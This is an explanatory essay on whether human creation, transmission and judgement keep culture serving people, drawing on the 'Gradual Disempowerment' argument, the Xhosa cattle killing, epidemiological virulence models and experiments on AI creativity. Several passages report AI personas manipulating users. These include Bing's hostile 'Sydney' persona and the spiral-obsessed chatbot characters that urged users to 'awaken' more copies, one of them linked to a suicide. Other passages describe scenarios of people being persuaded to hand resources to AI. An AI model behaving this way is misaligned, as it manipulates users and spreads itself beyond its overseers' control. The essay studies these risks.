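# Human participation as the mechanism that keeps culture responsive to human interests

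## What it means to say that people keep culture responsive

Researchers who study cultural evolution use "culture" to mean whatever people acquire from one another, including beliefs, practices, norms, knowledge, art and media. Many social scientists have held that culture on the whole serves the people who live by it. One explanation is that people do all the work of creating culture, passing it on and deciding what to keep. Few people keep singing a song that bores everyone, and few will teach or enforce a rule that hurts everyone who must follow it.

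The participation premise is the claim that culture serves people because people fill these roles. For most of history it mattered little in practice, since nobody else could fill them. It became an active question in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues used it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) to argue that humanity could lose influence over its own institutions without any AI system seizing power.

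### One recipe, three roles

Black Forest cake, the stock example in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026), illustrates three roles people play in culture. A cook who finds the cake too sweet cuts the sugar and adds sour cherries. This is creation, the making of a new cultural variant. A variant is one version of an item that people can copy and that competes with other versions. The cook teaches the new version to a daughter, who writes it down for a neighbour. This is transmission. Guests taste both cakes and ask for one of them again. This is judgement. One person can fill all three roles in an afternoon.

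Researchers use three terms from biology to describe the same events across a whole population. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines variation as the existence of different traits in a population, transmission as the passing of cultural information between individuals through observation or teaching, and selection as some traits becoming more or less common because individuals adopt them at different rates.

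Selection is a result, and people's judgement is only one of its causes. A cake recipe may spread because the cake photographs well, because cherries are cheap that year, or because the recipe is short enough to remember, even if nobody has judged it the better cake. Kulveit points out that no cake recipe runs to millions of words, uses the formalism of quantum field theory, or kills the cook. These limits came from human memory, attention and survival, and nobody had to enforce them.

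A 2024 recipe shows how AI can fill some of these roles while people fill others. Google's AI began advising people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add glue to the sauce. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on the forum Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit argues that human cooks would never have converged on such a recipe. But people made the joke and publicised it, and the episode was harmless largely because people still decided whether to cook the recipe.

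### Earlier versions of the idea

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski held a strong version of the view that culture serves people. In *A Scientific Theory of Culture and Other Essays*, first published in 1944, he laid down two axioms (Malinowski, 1961). The first is that every culture must satisfy biological needs such as nourishment, reproduction, shelter and safety. The second is that every achievement that uses artefacts or symbols serves a bodily need, directly or indirectly. Cooking also creates new needs, because people who live on stored and prepared food will starve if the techniques fail.

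Malinowski acknowledged the objection that, if the function of a custom is to satisfy a need, an anthropologist can always invent a need to match the custom. Clans were a difficult case, since many societies do well without them. Malinowski replied only that function is a guide for research, and that one might also study a "struggle for maintenance" among cultural forms. This struggle is close to the idea of selection, but Malinowski didn't develop it further.

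In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) proposed that tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots spread from brain to brain by imitation, much as genes spread from body to body. He called these units memes. The psychologist Susan Blackmore develops this idea in *Gene and Meme*, where she takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question of who benefits. She answers that memes are "selfish" in the same sense as genes, meaning that a variant that causes more copying becomes more common, whatever else it does to the people who copy it. On this view, a cake recipe that people find irresistible is a success even if it ruins their health.

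Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose work from the 1980s founded much of the modern study of cultural evolution, took a position between these two. In their models, people copy selectively, for instance by following the majority or imitating someone of high status. These habits let people acquire useful knowledge with little effort, but also lead them to adopt some harmful ideas and practices. Kulveit and colleagues take their evolutionary picture of culture from this tradition.

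Not everyone accepts this evolutionary view of culture. Gabora (2013), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, argues that natural selection explains slow accumulation in biology only because organisms do not pass on most of what they acquire in life. Culture lacks this restriction, so once somebody thinks of putting a handle on a cup, later cups can have handles. People rework ideas as they think about them, and Gabora holds that this deliberate change far outweighs the slow selection of copies. Lewens, in *Cultural selection*, argues more narrowly that one can explain how practices improve without appeal to cultural selection. If they are right, recipes are good mainly because cooks know what they are trying to make. The participation premise would survive, but it would depend much more on people's role in creating culture. Kulveit and colleagues call the evolutionary view just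 one way to understand culture, so their argument could hold even if that view is wrong.

### Machines in the same three processes

Brinkmann and colleagues use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that AI now affects variation, transmission and selection at once. Generative systems produce new images, texts and strategies. Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, explain and preserve recorded knowledge, but they also repeat the biases in that text and represent small languages poorly. Recommender systems select which items and people a user comes across.

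A well-documented case is the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, partly with moves that no strong human would have considered. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and reached superhuman strength in three days, after playing 4.9 million games against itself. Professional players' decisions had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, but then they improved sharply. Players copied the machine's moves and also began to find moves unlike both the machine's and those of earlier human players.

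Human Go got better when a machine took over a large part of creation, but Go is a favourable case because its rules fix what counts as winning and no program could change them. Cakes, songs and moral rules have no such fixed standard. Their success depends on tastes, which the supply of cakes and songs may itself change.

People also select among machines, by rating their answers during training and by choosing one product over another. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate process alongside machines' selection of culture. Human judgement could in principle shift from choosing recipes to choosing the system that recommends them. But this might not keep culture responsive in the same way, because a user who likes an assistant overall may never learn which recipes it left out.

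### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit and colleagues make parallel arguments about the economy, the state and culture. The one about culture runs roughly as follows.

1. Culture is at present fairly well aligned with people, meaning that it tends to give them what they want.
2. Some of this alignment is explicit. People steer culture on purpose when they produce and moderate content, criticise it, run schools and promote particular values.
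3. The rest is implicit. Cultural variants have always needed human hosts, people who carry them and can pass them on, so variants that helped their hosts often spread further.
4. The printing press, the video camera and web analytics changed culture enormously, but people stayed indispensable to it. AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human cognition in all the roles it plays in cultural evolution.
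5. Once AI systems create, spread and select culture, variants gain from being easy for AI to understand and transmit, or from being useful to AI systems. AI also speeds up the making and testing of variants, which leaves people less time to learn which ones hurt them.
6. Both the explicit and the implicit alignment may therefore weaken, and culture may drift away from people.

The opening step requires only that existing systems have some alignment with human preferences, and that there is some mechanism that AI could undermine. In a footnote, the paper clarifies that it does not claim these systems completely satisfy human preferences, and that it takes no position on whether they are just.

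They also remark that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a culture without it. This is a fair explanation of why people overlook it, but it is also a reason for caution about the sixth step, because there is no past culture without human hosts to compare with ours. The evidence has to come from partial cases, and their one example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

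*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the Sydney episode as a strain of culture spread by the AI training loop and not by humans. This is an overstatement, because in Sahoo's own account users drew the persona out and news stories carried it into the data. Vendors now usually modify their public models to keep the persona from emerging, which is ordinary explicit steering. The episode is decent evidence for the fifth step, that ease of reproduction by machines can help a variant spread, but weak evidence for the sixth.

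### Three mechanisms inside one premise

"People keep culture responsive" runs together at least three mechanisms, and AI threatens them at different points.

Culture has needed living people to carry it, so a belief or practice that killed everyone who adopted it could not last. This limits how harmful culture can be, but it doesn't make culture pleasant or wise. The limit fails only when a belief or practice can persist and spread without people.

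Culture has also had to appeal to human minds. A recipe must be memorable enough to repeat and tempting enough to cook. This mechanism is much harder to remove, because it needs only a human audience. Even if AI invented every cake, the cakes would still have to appeal to the people who eat them, and an AI that tests thousands of variants may become very good at making them appealing. But what appeals to people doesn't always serve their interests. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a variant can win people over because it is useful, because it resonates emotionally, or because it exploits a cognitive bias.

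People also steer culture deliberately, as when a school drops sugary cake from its menu or a critic persuades readers that a fashionable dish is bad. Steering can correct for bad things that spread because they appeal to people. It requires people who notice a problem, agree on it and have the power to act. They don't have to make anything themselves, so steering could continue even if people stopped creating culture. It could also fail while people were still creating all of it.

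Losing the host mechanism would not by itself push culture toward harm. One reader of Kulveit's essay commented that ideas that do not need a particular group of people should be neutral toward that group, and that nothing so far makes them harmful to it. This seems right, so harm would need a further cause. Kulveit's candidate is a cultural variant that persuades people to put resources into spreading it through AI systems. Such a variant would still depend on appealing to people, so that appeal is both a safeguard and the most likely way for harmful culture to take hold.

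### Interests, preferences and what is good

People's preferences are what they want or choose, while their interests are what is good for them. If a cake recipe gets sweeter every year because guests keep choosing the sweeter cake, it follows their preferences but may go against their interest in staying healthy.

The literature moves between human interests and human preferences. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment by what humans want, but in their chapter on culture they write mostly about welfare and benefits to hosts. Their original abstract describes implicit alignment with "human interests", which the abstract of the conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), replaces with "human preferences". The choice of word affects the conclusion. If AI-made entertainment gives people exactly what they choose but leaves them worse off, culture has drifted from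 their interests but not from their preferences.

Preferences are also a shaky standard because culture helps to form them, a problem economists discuss as endogenous taste. Kulveit and colleagues grant this, citing the modern Western regard for individual freedom, which many earlier cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible. They reply that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. This reply works only if "aligned" refers to interests, and it requires a measure of welfare that does not depend on what people say they want.

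Sahoo takes this worry further, arguing that cultural loss goes unnoticed because people would experience it as a change in their own wishes. Sahoo's definition of "memetic capture" includes a failure to recognise the process, so complaints would count as evidence against capture. Silence would be compatible with capture, but contented people are also silent, so we could not tell from silence alone whether capture had occurred.

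A responsive culture changes when people's interests change or when it harms them. Such a culture isn't necessarily good, since it may respond to the interests of a few or at somebody else's expense. Kulveit and colleagues attribute revoked rights and genocide, among other outcomes, to societies that still depended on people throughout. Conversely, they describe a future in which human-oriented culture flourishes while most culture comes from AI, and they compare it with Indigenous cultures in North America that are artistically vigorous and politically marginal. They do not call this outcome obviously bad in itself, but they object that people would be far less able to steer what came next.

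### What would count against the premise

Malinowski's difficulty also applies here, because a claim that fits every possible culture explains none of them. The premise that human participation keeps culture responsive avoids this difficulty only if some observation would count against it, and two observations would.

Participation would not be enough to keep culture responsive if people created, transmitted and judged culture as actively as ever while a practice that plainly harms them stayed the same. It would not be necessary if culture went on serving people after they withdrew. In cooking, for example, AI systems might invent, teach and rate the recipes, and the recipes might still change as fast as they used to when an allergy becomes common. A single case of either kind would not settle much, because the premise is most plausible as a claim about tendencies. The test is whether harmful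 variants last longer where people participate less.

To test this one has to measure participation and responsiveness separately. Sahoo proposes an index for the former, with four components: the human share of widely consumed works (π_p), the human share of decisions about curation and distribution (π_s), the extent of cultural interaction between humans as against interaction with AI (π_r), and the diversity of AI-made and AI-curated culture relative to a human baseline (π_d). The index is their weighted average,

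C-HII = w_p π_p + w_s π_s + w_r π_r + w_d π_d,

where the weights add up to 1.

An average of this sort can hide which human role keeps culture responsive. Suppose the components are weighted equally, and interaction and diversity are both 0.5. A country where people make 20 per cent of the works and take 80 per cent of the curation decisions then scores 0.5, as does a country with those two figures reversed. Yet if judgement matters more than creation, the two should respond quite differently to a harmful fashion. The index also doesn't measure whether anyone is better off. It would be more informative to study each role separately. For example, if a cooking site has AI write its recipes but leaves the ratings to people, and still drops bad recipes as quickly as before, then human creation was not what kept its recipes good.

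## Why culture that destroys its carriers tends to die out

The need for living carriers is the weakest of the mechanisms that tie culture to people's interests, since it weeds out only beliefs and practices that kill or ruin their followers. It is also the most general, because it works even when nobody notices the harm or objects to it.

### The Xhosa cattle killing

Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* uses the example of the Xhosa, in what is now South Africa. In 1856 a teenage Xhosa girl named Nongqawuse reported a message from the spirits of the dead: if her people slaughtered their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better herds and drive out the British. By Kulveit's account, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the belief died with the community it destroyed.

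The historian Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, gives the same two figures and adds that at least another 40,000 people left their homes in search of food. He also estimates that 85 per cent of Xhosa men killed their cattle. That estimate is rougher because, as Peires explains in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986), it comes from the fall in the male population of seven badly affected chiefdoms during 1857. It therefore counts men who died or left, not men who killed their cattle.

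Kulveit's figures are accurate, but the claim that the belief died with its community is wrong. Nongqawuse first promised the resurrection for August 1856. It did not happen, and further disappointments followed until May 1857. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, blamed the first failure on people who had sold their cattle instead of sacrificing them. Nongqawuse and her uncle also blamed those who refused to kill theirs. When the movement collapsed, tens of thousands of Xhosa were still alive and had seen the prophecy fail.

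Related prophecies had circulated for decades and continued to circulate afterwards. Around 1818 the prophet Nxele promised that the dead would rise and told people to slaughter their red cattle. In the early 1850s another prophet, Mlanjeni, demanded the slaughter of yellow and dun-coloured cattle. Prophecies of a redeemer called the Broad-Chested One stayed influential well into the twentieth century. The late nineteenth-century version that Peires quotes foretells family strife followed by lasting peace, and contains no order to kill cattle. The deadliest version vanished while milder ones persisted, which fits the mechanism better than Kulveit's own account does, although the failed predictions might explain it equally well.

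### A model from epidemiology

Kulveit compares harmful culture to a disease. Biologists once expected parasites to evolve until they did no harm, since a dead host infects nobody. From around 1980 many of them came to accept a different view, which Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, review. A parasite that multiplies faster is more likely to infect others, but also more likely to kill its host. In a simple form of the model,

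R0 = β(v) / (μ + γ + v).

Here R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects while everyone else is still susceptible. Virulence, v, is the extra death rate that the infection causes, and β(v) is the rate at which an infected person infects others, which depends on v. The background death rate is μ and the recovery rate is γ, so an infection lasts 1/(μ + γ + v) on average. The disease spreads if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

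For a belief, γ is the rate at which people abandon it. In a hypothetical sect, members ruin their health by fasting and by preaching through the night. Greater sacrifice attracts more converts, but with diminishing returns. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose members die of ordinary causes at a rate of 0.02 a year and lose their faith at a rate of 0.08 a year, and β(v) = 0.1 + 0.9v/(0.2 + v).

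| Extra death rate per year (v) | Converts per member per year (β) | Average years as a member | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Each member wins the most converts in total, two on average, when the sect's demands double the rate at which it loses members. A gentler sect converts too few people, and one with an extra death rate above 0.7 shrinks. The model therefore predicts moderate harm rather than none. Even this limit on harm depends on sacrifice having diminishing returns. If converts increased in a straight line with sacrifice, evolution would push harm as high as it could go, as *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (Visher, Evensen and colleagues, 2021) explains for diseases.

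Among the Xhosa, sacrifice seems to have helped the belief spread. When a man slaughtered his cattle, Chief Mhala took it as proof that the man had given up witchcraft, which put pressure on anyone who still had a herd.

The biological evidence for the trade-off is weaker than its fame suggests. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* (Kun, Hubai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the link between transmission and virulence rests on nine studies and is not statistically significant. It also notes that death from COVID-19 does not shorten the period in which a patient is infectious, and that people can catch Ebola from corpses. These facts weaken Kulveit's suggestions that COVID-19 spread well partly because it spared most of its hosts and that Ebola spreads poorly because it kills too fast. The trade-off also does not always limit virulence in time to save the hosts. *Rapid evolution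 of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution* describes a laboratory experiment in which a parasite grew more harmful until its hosts died out.

How a parasite spreads also affects how much it harms its host. Most models predict that parasites whose spores survive long outside a host will be more virulent, an idea biologists call the Curse of the Pharaoh. Writing similarly allows a doctrine to survive after its last believer has died, but a book cannot revise the doctrine or act on it, so the doctrine has no effect until somebody reads it. Parasites that pass from parent to child tend to be milder because they depend on the host having children, and Cressler and colleagues find strong experimental support for this. By analogy, customs that people learn from their parents should on average be safer than those they pick up from strangers.

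### When machines also carry the belief

Now suppose that AI systems can also carry the sect's doctrine and pass it to one another as well as to people. Each machine copy produces three more machine copies a year, and operators delete a copy after a year on average. The machine-to-machine R0 is then 3/1 = 3. This calculation doesn't include the human death rate v, so if people never pass the doctrine back to machines, it spreads among machines at the same rate whether it is harmless to people or kills them within a week.

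If people do pass the culture back to machines, their deaths reduce its spread. When each human believer creates 0.1 machine copies a year and each machine copy converts one person, raising v from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the combined R0 only from about 3.4 to 3.1, whereas the same change halved R0 among people alone.

*The ghost of hosts past* gives the general rule for parasites that infect several host species but cannot adjust their virulence to each. They evolve a compromise level of virulence, weighted by how much each species contributes to transmission, so a species that contributes almost nothing has almost no influence on how much the parasite harms it.

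Something close to this happened on poultry farms, where chickens were given a vaccine against Marek's disease that prevented symptoms but did not stop the virus from multiplying or spreading. As Kun and colleagues recount, vaccinated birds could then carry strains that would otherwise have killed them before the virus could spread. Unvaccinated birds died faster, but the virus no longer depended on them. Their deaths were a by-product of what helped it spread among the vaccinated majority.

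### Competition between communities

Ruinous customs can also disappear along with whole communities. If a custom leaves a village too poor or divided to defend itself, its neighbours may take its land, and the survivors may adopt the neighbours' ways. Researchers call this selection between groups.

The cattle killing is a partial example. Almost all of the Mfengu, an ethnic group allied with the British Cape Colony, refused to kill their cattle, although disease had already taken at least 90 per cent of some herds. Chief Anta's Xhosa refused as well. Many of the councillors who had kept their cattle came out of the famine well off and bought ploughs and waggons. The colonial government, meanwhile, gave most of the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its own black clients.

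Yet much of this outcome was due to luck and force. The cattle disease never reached Anta's herds, which Peires thinks is probably why Anta's people saw no need for the prophecy. The settlers gained land because a colonial state backed them, and its earlier wars had helped to make the Xhosa desperate. In the short run, people also moved towards the ruinous custom, and they did so within months, faster than any community could fail. Chief Kama, a Christian who opposed the cattle-killing, lost most of his followers to a nephew who supported it.

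This kind of selection can be slow. Suppose that half of a region's communities follow a harmful custom, and that in each generation the custom causes 5 per cent of the communities that follow it to collapse. Surviving communities of both kinds replace the collapsed ones in proportion to their numbers. The custom then takes about 57 generations, or some 1,400 years, to fall from 50 per cent of communities to 5 per cent.

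People can learn much faster than this by watching what happens to their neighbours. One reader of Kulveit's essay argued that such learning usually limits dangerous beliefs, but that it fails for beliefs that are held worldwide or have no immediate ill effects. People who take a slow poison, for example, have time to recommend it to others before it harms them. Another reader pointed out that toxic Chinese elixirs of immortality stayed in use for centuries.

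Selection through the death of carriers or the defeat of communities does not protect people's welfare. A custom can make everyone miserable for centuries as long as they raise children and hold their land. Competition may reward cruelty, and Kulveit notes that the worst ideologies to persist tend to direct their harm at outsiders. The Xhosa who kept their cattle were not necessarily more generous than those who killed theirs. Many had begun to sell the food that custom expected them to share, and other Xhosa called them "hard", a word that also meant stingy.

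### Does the argument prove too much?

Several readers objected to Kulveit's use of the Xhosa as an example of extinction, since there are now more than nine million Xhosa. One reader added that most of the world's ideas do not need Xhosa brains to spread, so if Kulveit's argument were right, world culture should by now have become incompatible with Xhosa survival.

Culture shaped by other people is fairly safe for the Xhosa partly because other people have much the same bodies. A diet that kept killing Danes would not last in Denmark, so Danish diets are fairly safe for everyone. AI systems do not eat or raise children, so a practice that suits them may not be safe for people. The history of the Xhosa is also less reassuring than their present numbers. The ideas that justified British settlement spread without Xhosa believers, and the Xhosa lost much of their land to people who held those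 ideas. But that harm came from a conflict over land and cattle, and would not have happened merely because British ideas could spread without the Xhosa.

Biology suggests that indifference can be harmless or harmful, which bears on the objection that indifference to people is not hostility. Lievens, Perreau and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposing parasite fitness reveals the basis of specialization*, infected two species of brine shrimp with two gut parasites and followed the animals for two months. Each parasite did well in one species and spread poorly in the other. Natural selection had not adapted either parasite to its unsuitable host, where one did no measurable harm and the other was highly virulent, although it gained little from the virulence.

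Viruses that jump to humans from distantly related animals such as bats tend to be deadlier than those from other primates. Visher and colleagues attribute this to differences between the hosts' bodies, but warn that mild infections that spread poorly can easily go unnoticed. If the analogy holds, culture adapted to machines would have unpredictable effects on people, and most of it might be merely irrelevant to them. This conclusion is weaker than Kulveit's statement that such culture "could be arbitrarily bad for humans", but compatible with it.

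### Kulveit's scenarios

When a reader asked for concrete dangers, Kulveit listed several. People might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and hand over their resources. They might upload their minds, with unclear results, or "merge" with AI in a way that leaves them as puppets. They might plug into machines that produce constant pleasure and stop caring about anything else. AI-mediated culture might gradually restrict their freedom in the name of preventing harm. Or an ideology's proponents might claim to have solved morality and ask people to sacrifice their resources to fairly random causes.

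All but one of these scenarios rely on persuasion, and in the remaining one people would at least have to tolerate the restrictions. The scenarios therefore depend on what appeals to people, which later sections discuss, and on whether people, as consumers, can refuse what they dislike. Several would also leave people alive. Culture's need for living carriers never ruled out a life of pointless pleasure or petty restrictions, so the loss of this mechanism cannot be what makes such a life possible.

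The tendency of destructive culture to die out with its carriers matters most for scenarios that end in death or a mass transfer of resources. A human sect that invents a fatal doctrine dies before it can improve it. AI systems that produced such a doctrine would outlive its first believers and could try another version. Lethal ideas would then no longer die out with their believers, though something would still have to make them arise and catch on. One sceptical reader compared the danger to social media, where platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them flourish. This reader expected mild versions of the problem, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at perhaps 10 per cent if people had trustworthy AI advisers.

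Kulveit replies that money and votes do not protect people whose goals have changed, and writes that the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle. Peires's evidence makes this plausible. A colonial official described the cattle-killing as a movement of the common people, and when missionaries pointed out that some chiefs disapproved, believers answered that they did not care for their chiefs.

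### How independent are the machines?

For now, culture can't easily survive in AI systems without people, who build the systems, pay for the electricity and decide which ones to keep. Developers also influence what culture the systems carry. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training then brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. Developers are unlikely to keep that character for long if it repels customers.

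The best-known candidate for culture that exists in machines still relied on people to carry it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot characters that shared an odd fascination with spirals and encouraged users to "awaken" more of them. People posted the characters' texts online, and others pasted them into their own chatbots. Lopez judged most of these relationships parasitic but many of them benign, with effects ranging from preventing a suicide to causing one.

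Raymond Douglas applies the epidemiological model to such characters in *Persona Parasitology*. A character that spreads through a long relationship with its user should evolve to do less harm, because it needs a user who can still function. As a test, Douglas proposed that if the characters still looked much alike in late 2026, with the same style and the same kind of user, that would count against strong selection. A commenter doubted that they evolve by natural selection at all. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because an AI system that can predict what will persuade a reader doesn't need to wait for random variants to succeed or fail.

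Some of the dependence on people is already weakening. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases to the public. Somebody still has to run a stored model before it can pass anything on. People also sometimes defend models. One reader of Kulveit's essay pointed to users who fought to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o available, presumably to their own detriment.

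If people can switch machines off, harm to humans can again limit a doctrine's spread. In the example above, operators deleted each machine copy after a year on average. If they saw that the doctrine was killing people and deleted copies four times as fast, the machine-to-machine R0 would fall from 3 to 0.75, and the doctrine would die out among machines. But operators can only respond to harm they notice and care about, and operators persuaded by the doctrine would keep its machines running.

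## What people contribute when they create

A harmful custom may die out with its followers, but someone still has to create a better one. The same is true of art and media, where listeners who reject every song on offer still need someone to write the one they want.

Suppose a songwriter's father has dementia and one day mistakes her for a stranger. She knows no song about this, so she starts writing one. She tries a waltz because he used to dance, then drops it because it makes the scene too sweet. She cuts a clever verse that sounds false. Before anyone else hears the song, she has taken a problem from her own life, tried versions she expected to suit it, and thrown most of them away. Gabora emphasises this kind of deliberate reworking.

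Much of what people create doesn't fill a gap in the culture. Songwriters copy last year's hits, and studios order sequels. But only a few people need to notice a gap and fill it, since others can copy what they make.

### How supply limits choice

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the range of supply matters. Suppose each song has a score for how well it meets some need, the scores follow a bell curve, and the public eventually finds the best song in any batch. One source's songs average 5, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.5. A second source's songs average only 4, but with a standard deviation of 1. The expected score of the best song is as follows.

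| Songs in the batch | Best from the uniform source | Best from the varied source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The uniform source is better for people who try only a few songs, but those who try many and keep the best do better with the varied source, even though its average song is worse. Average quality can therefore rise while the best work a culture ever finds gets worse.

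Experiments on AI and creativity measure both the average quality of works and their variety. They measure variety by how much the works differ in meaning, not in quality, so the table is only a guide to why the results matter.

### One person in a chain of machines

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) split the writing of a very short story into a chain of six steps, each done by a different contributor: planning, writing, reviewing, revising, and a second round of reviewing and revising. In some chains, people did all the steps. In others, separate copies of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, did them all. In the rest, people did one kind of job and the model did the others.

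The experiment used 333 participants and produced 427 story versions. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity on a seven-point scale without knowing who wrote them. To measure diversity, the researchers used software to compare each story's meaning with that of other stories from the same prompt and type of chain. They subtracted the average similarity from 1, so a higher score means more varied stories.

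The all-AI stories scored higher than the all-human stories for creativity (5.10 versus 4.35) but lower for diversity (0.19 versus 0.53). When people did a single job in an AI chain, the diversity of the final stories was 0.40 if they revised, 0.36 if they planned, 0.28 if they wrote the draft and 0.21 if they reviewed. Creativity did not differ significantly among these four arrangements, although it was lowest on average when people revised.

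Reviewing comes closest to what this report calls judgement, and it added almost no variety. But the reviewers could only comment, and the model mostly did not follow their advice. An editor who could refuse to publish the story might have had more effect.

First drafts were similarly diverse whether the person supplied the plan or wrote the draft from an AI plan. The model's later revisions removed more of that diversity when the person had written the draft. People's ideas about what should happen in a story seem to survive rewriting better than their ways of telling it.

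Li and colleagues also had another AI model classify each change in the all-human and all-AI chains. Fourteen per cent of the people's changes dropped something from the story, and 8 per cent gave an existing element a new identity or function. Forty-four per cent of the AI's changes only reworded existing text. Separate AI chains given a prompt about a machine becoming conscious arrived at the same plot, in which a researcher treats the machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter. One human chain began with a draft about a young man sleeping on a bench, which had little to do with the prompt. The next person turned the scene into an AI's first moments of consciousness, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

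The writers were amateurs paid $3.25 to work from prompts they hadn't chosen, so the experiment can't show what a writer gains from having lived through the subject. The model is also old, and its settings may have made its stories more alike than necessary. When the researchers increased the randomness or gave each copy of the model a different persona, diversity rose but stayed below the human level.

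The researchers also discarded 40 of the 467 stories. Some of these were much the same tale about a dragon and a world without pain, submitted by several participants, and the researchers suspected it came from an outside source. Removing them was reasonable, but nobody filters such stories out of the internet, so what people now publish as their own may be less varied than the all-human figure suggests.

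### When AI ideas make people's work more alike

Most people who use AI to write are still in charge of the work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then judged the stories.

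In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher on novelty than those who worked alone, and 9.0 per cent higher on "usefulness", meaning suitability for the readers and for publication. The writers who had done worst on an earlier creativity test gained most. But the stories written with access to AI ideas were more similar to one another. Similarity rose by less than one point on a 100-point scale, or about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use the tool but everybody bears the loss of variety.

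*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect on diversity. Its 844 volunteers thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Each volunteer first saw six ideas. In the control group, all six came from earlier participants, while in other groups some came from ChatGPT. Each answer then became an example for the next people in a chain of 20 turns.

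Seeing many AI ideas did not change how creative the answers were, but it made them more varied as a set. In the control group, answers grew more alike as the chain went on because people picked up one another's ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the AI ideas interrupted this. They point out that their volunteers only saw AI ideas among others, whereas people in most earlier experiments worked directly with an AI system.

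The two results are compatible. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers without AI each started from their own thoughts, so giving writers a shared source of ideas made their stories more alike. Ashkinaze's volunteers were already copying one another, so an outside source made their ideas more varied. If this explanation is right, AI makes culture less varied where it replaces independent starting points, but can make it more varied where people are already repeating one another's ideas.

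Later work mostly points towards narrowing. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which AI texts added new content more slowly than human texts as the collections grew, even when the researchers varied the prompts. They also cite evidence that models from different companies resemble one another. If so, having writers use different models would not help much.

### Pictures without a purpose

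Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, removed people from the process. One AI system drew a picture from a sentence, another described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from the description. Each run repeated this loop 100 times, and there were 700 runs, one for each combination of 100 varied starting sentences and seven levels of randomness.

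One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to sell the public a fragile peace deal. The pictures moved from a politician with a newspaper to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious red room. The other runs also ended in stock scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the endings into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". They got similar results when they repeated the experiment with every combination of four image generators and four captioning systems.

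The researchers' statement that all runs converged on nearly identical pictures is too strong. Their method for sorting the endings would find groups in almost any collection, and some of the 12 groups are as broad as "natural landscapes and animals". Some longer runs also switched suddenly to a different stock scene after several hundred rounds, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*.

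Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that people who pass stories or drawings along a chain also simplify them and pull them towards what they expect. Their experiment had no human chains for comparison. But in *‘Visual elevator music’*, the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal (2026) points out that the narrowing in the experiment began without the systems being retrained on their own output. He adds that people who work with AI often choose among its suggestions instead of starting from nothing.

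The prime minister's difficulty in selling a peace deal disappeared from the picture. It is hard to draw or describe, unlike a desk or a bookcase. A human illustrator who knew what the picture was for would have rejected the empty room. Nothing in either system's task called for rejecting it, since each only had to describe or draw what it received.

Machines can produce novelty when they have a goal to test it against, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Elgammal reports from his own research that creative systems need incentives to depart from what is normal. Such an incentive would probably have kept the loop away from lighthouses, but an unusual picture can still be of no use to anybody. In art, much of the maker's contribution is deciding what counts as success.

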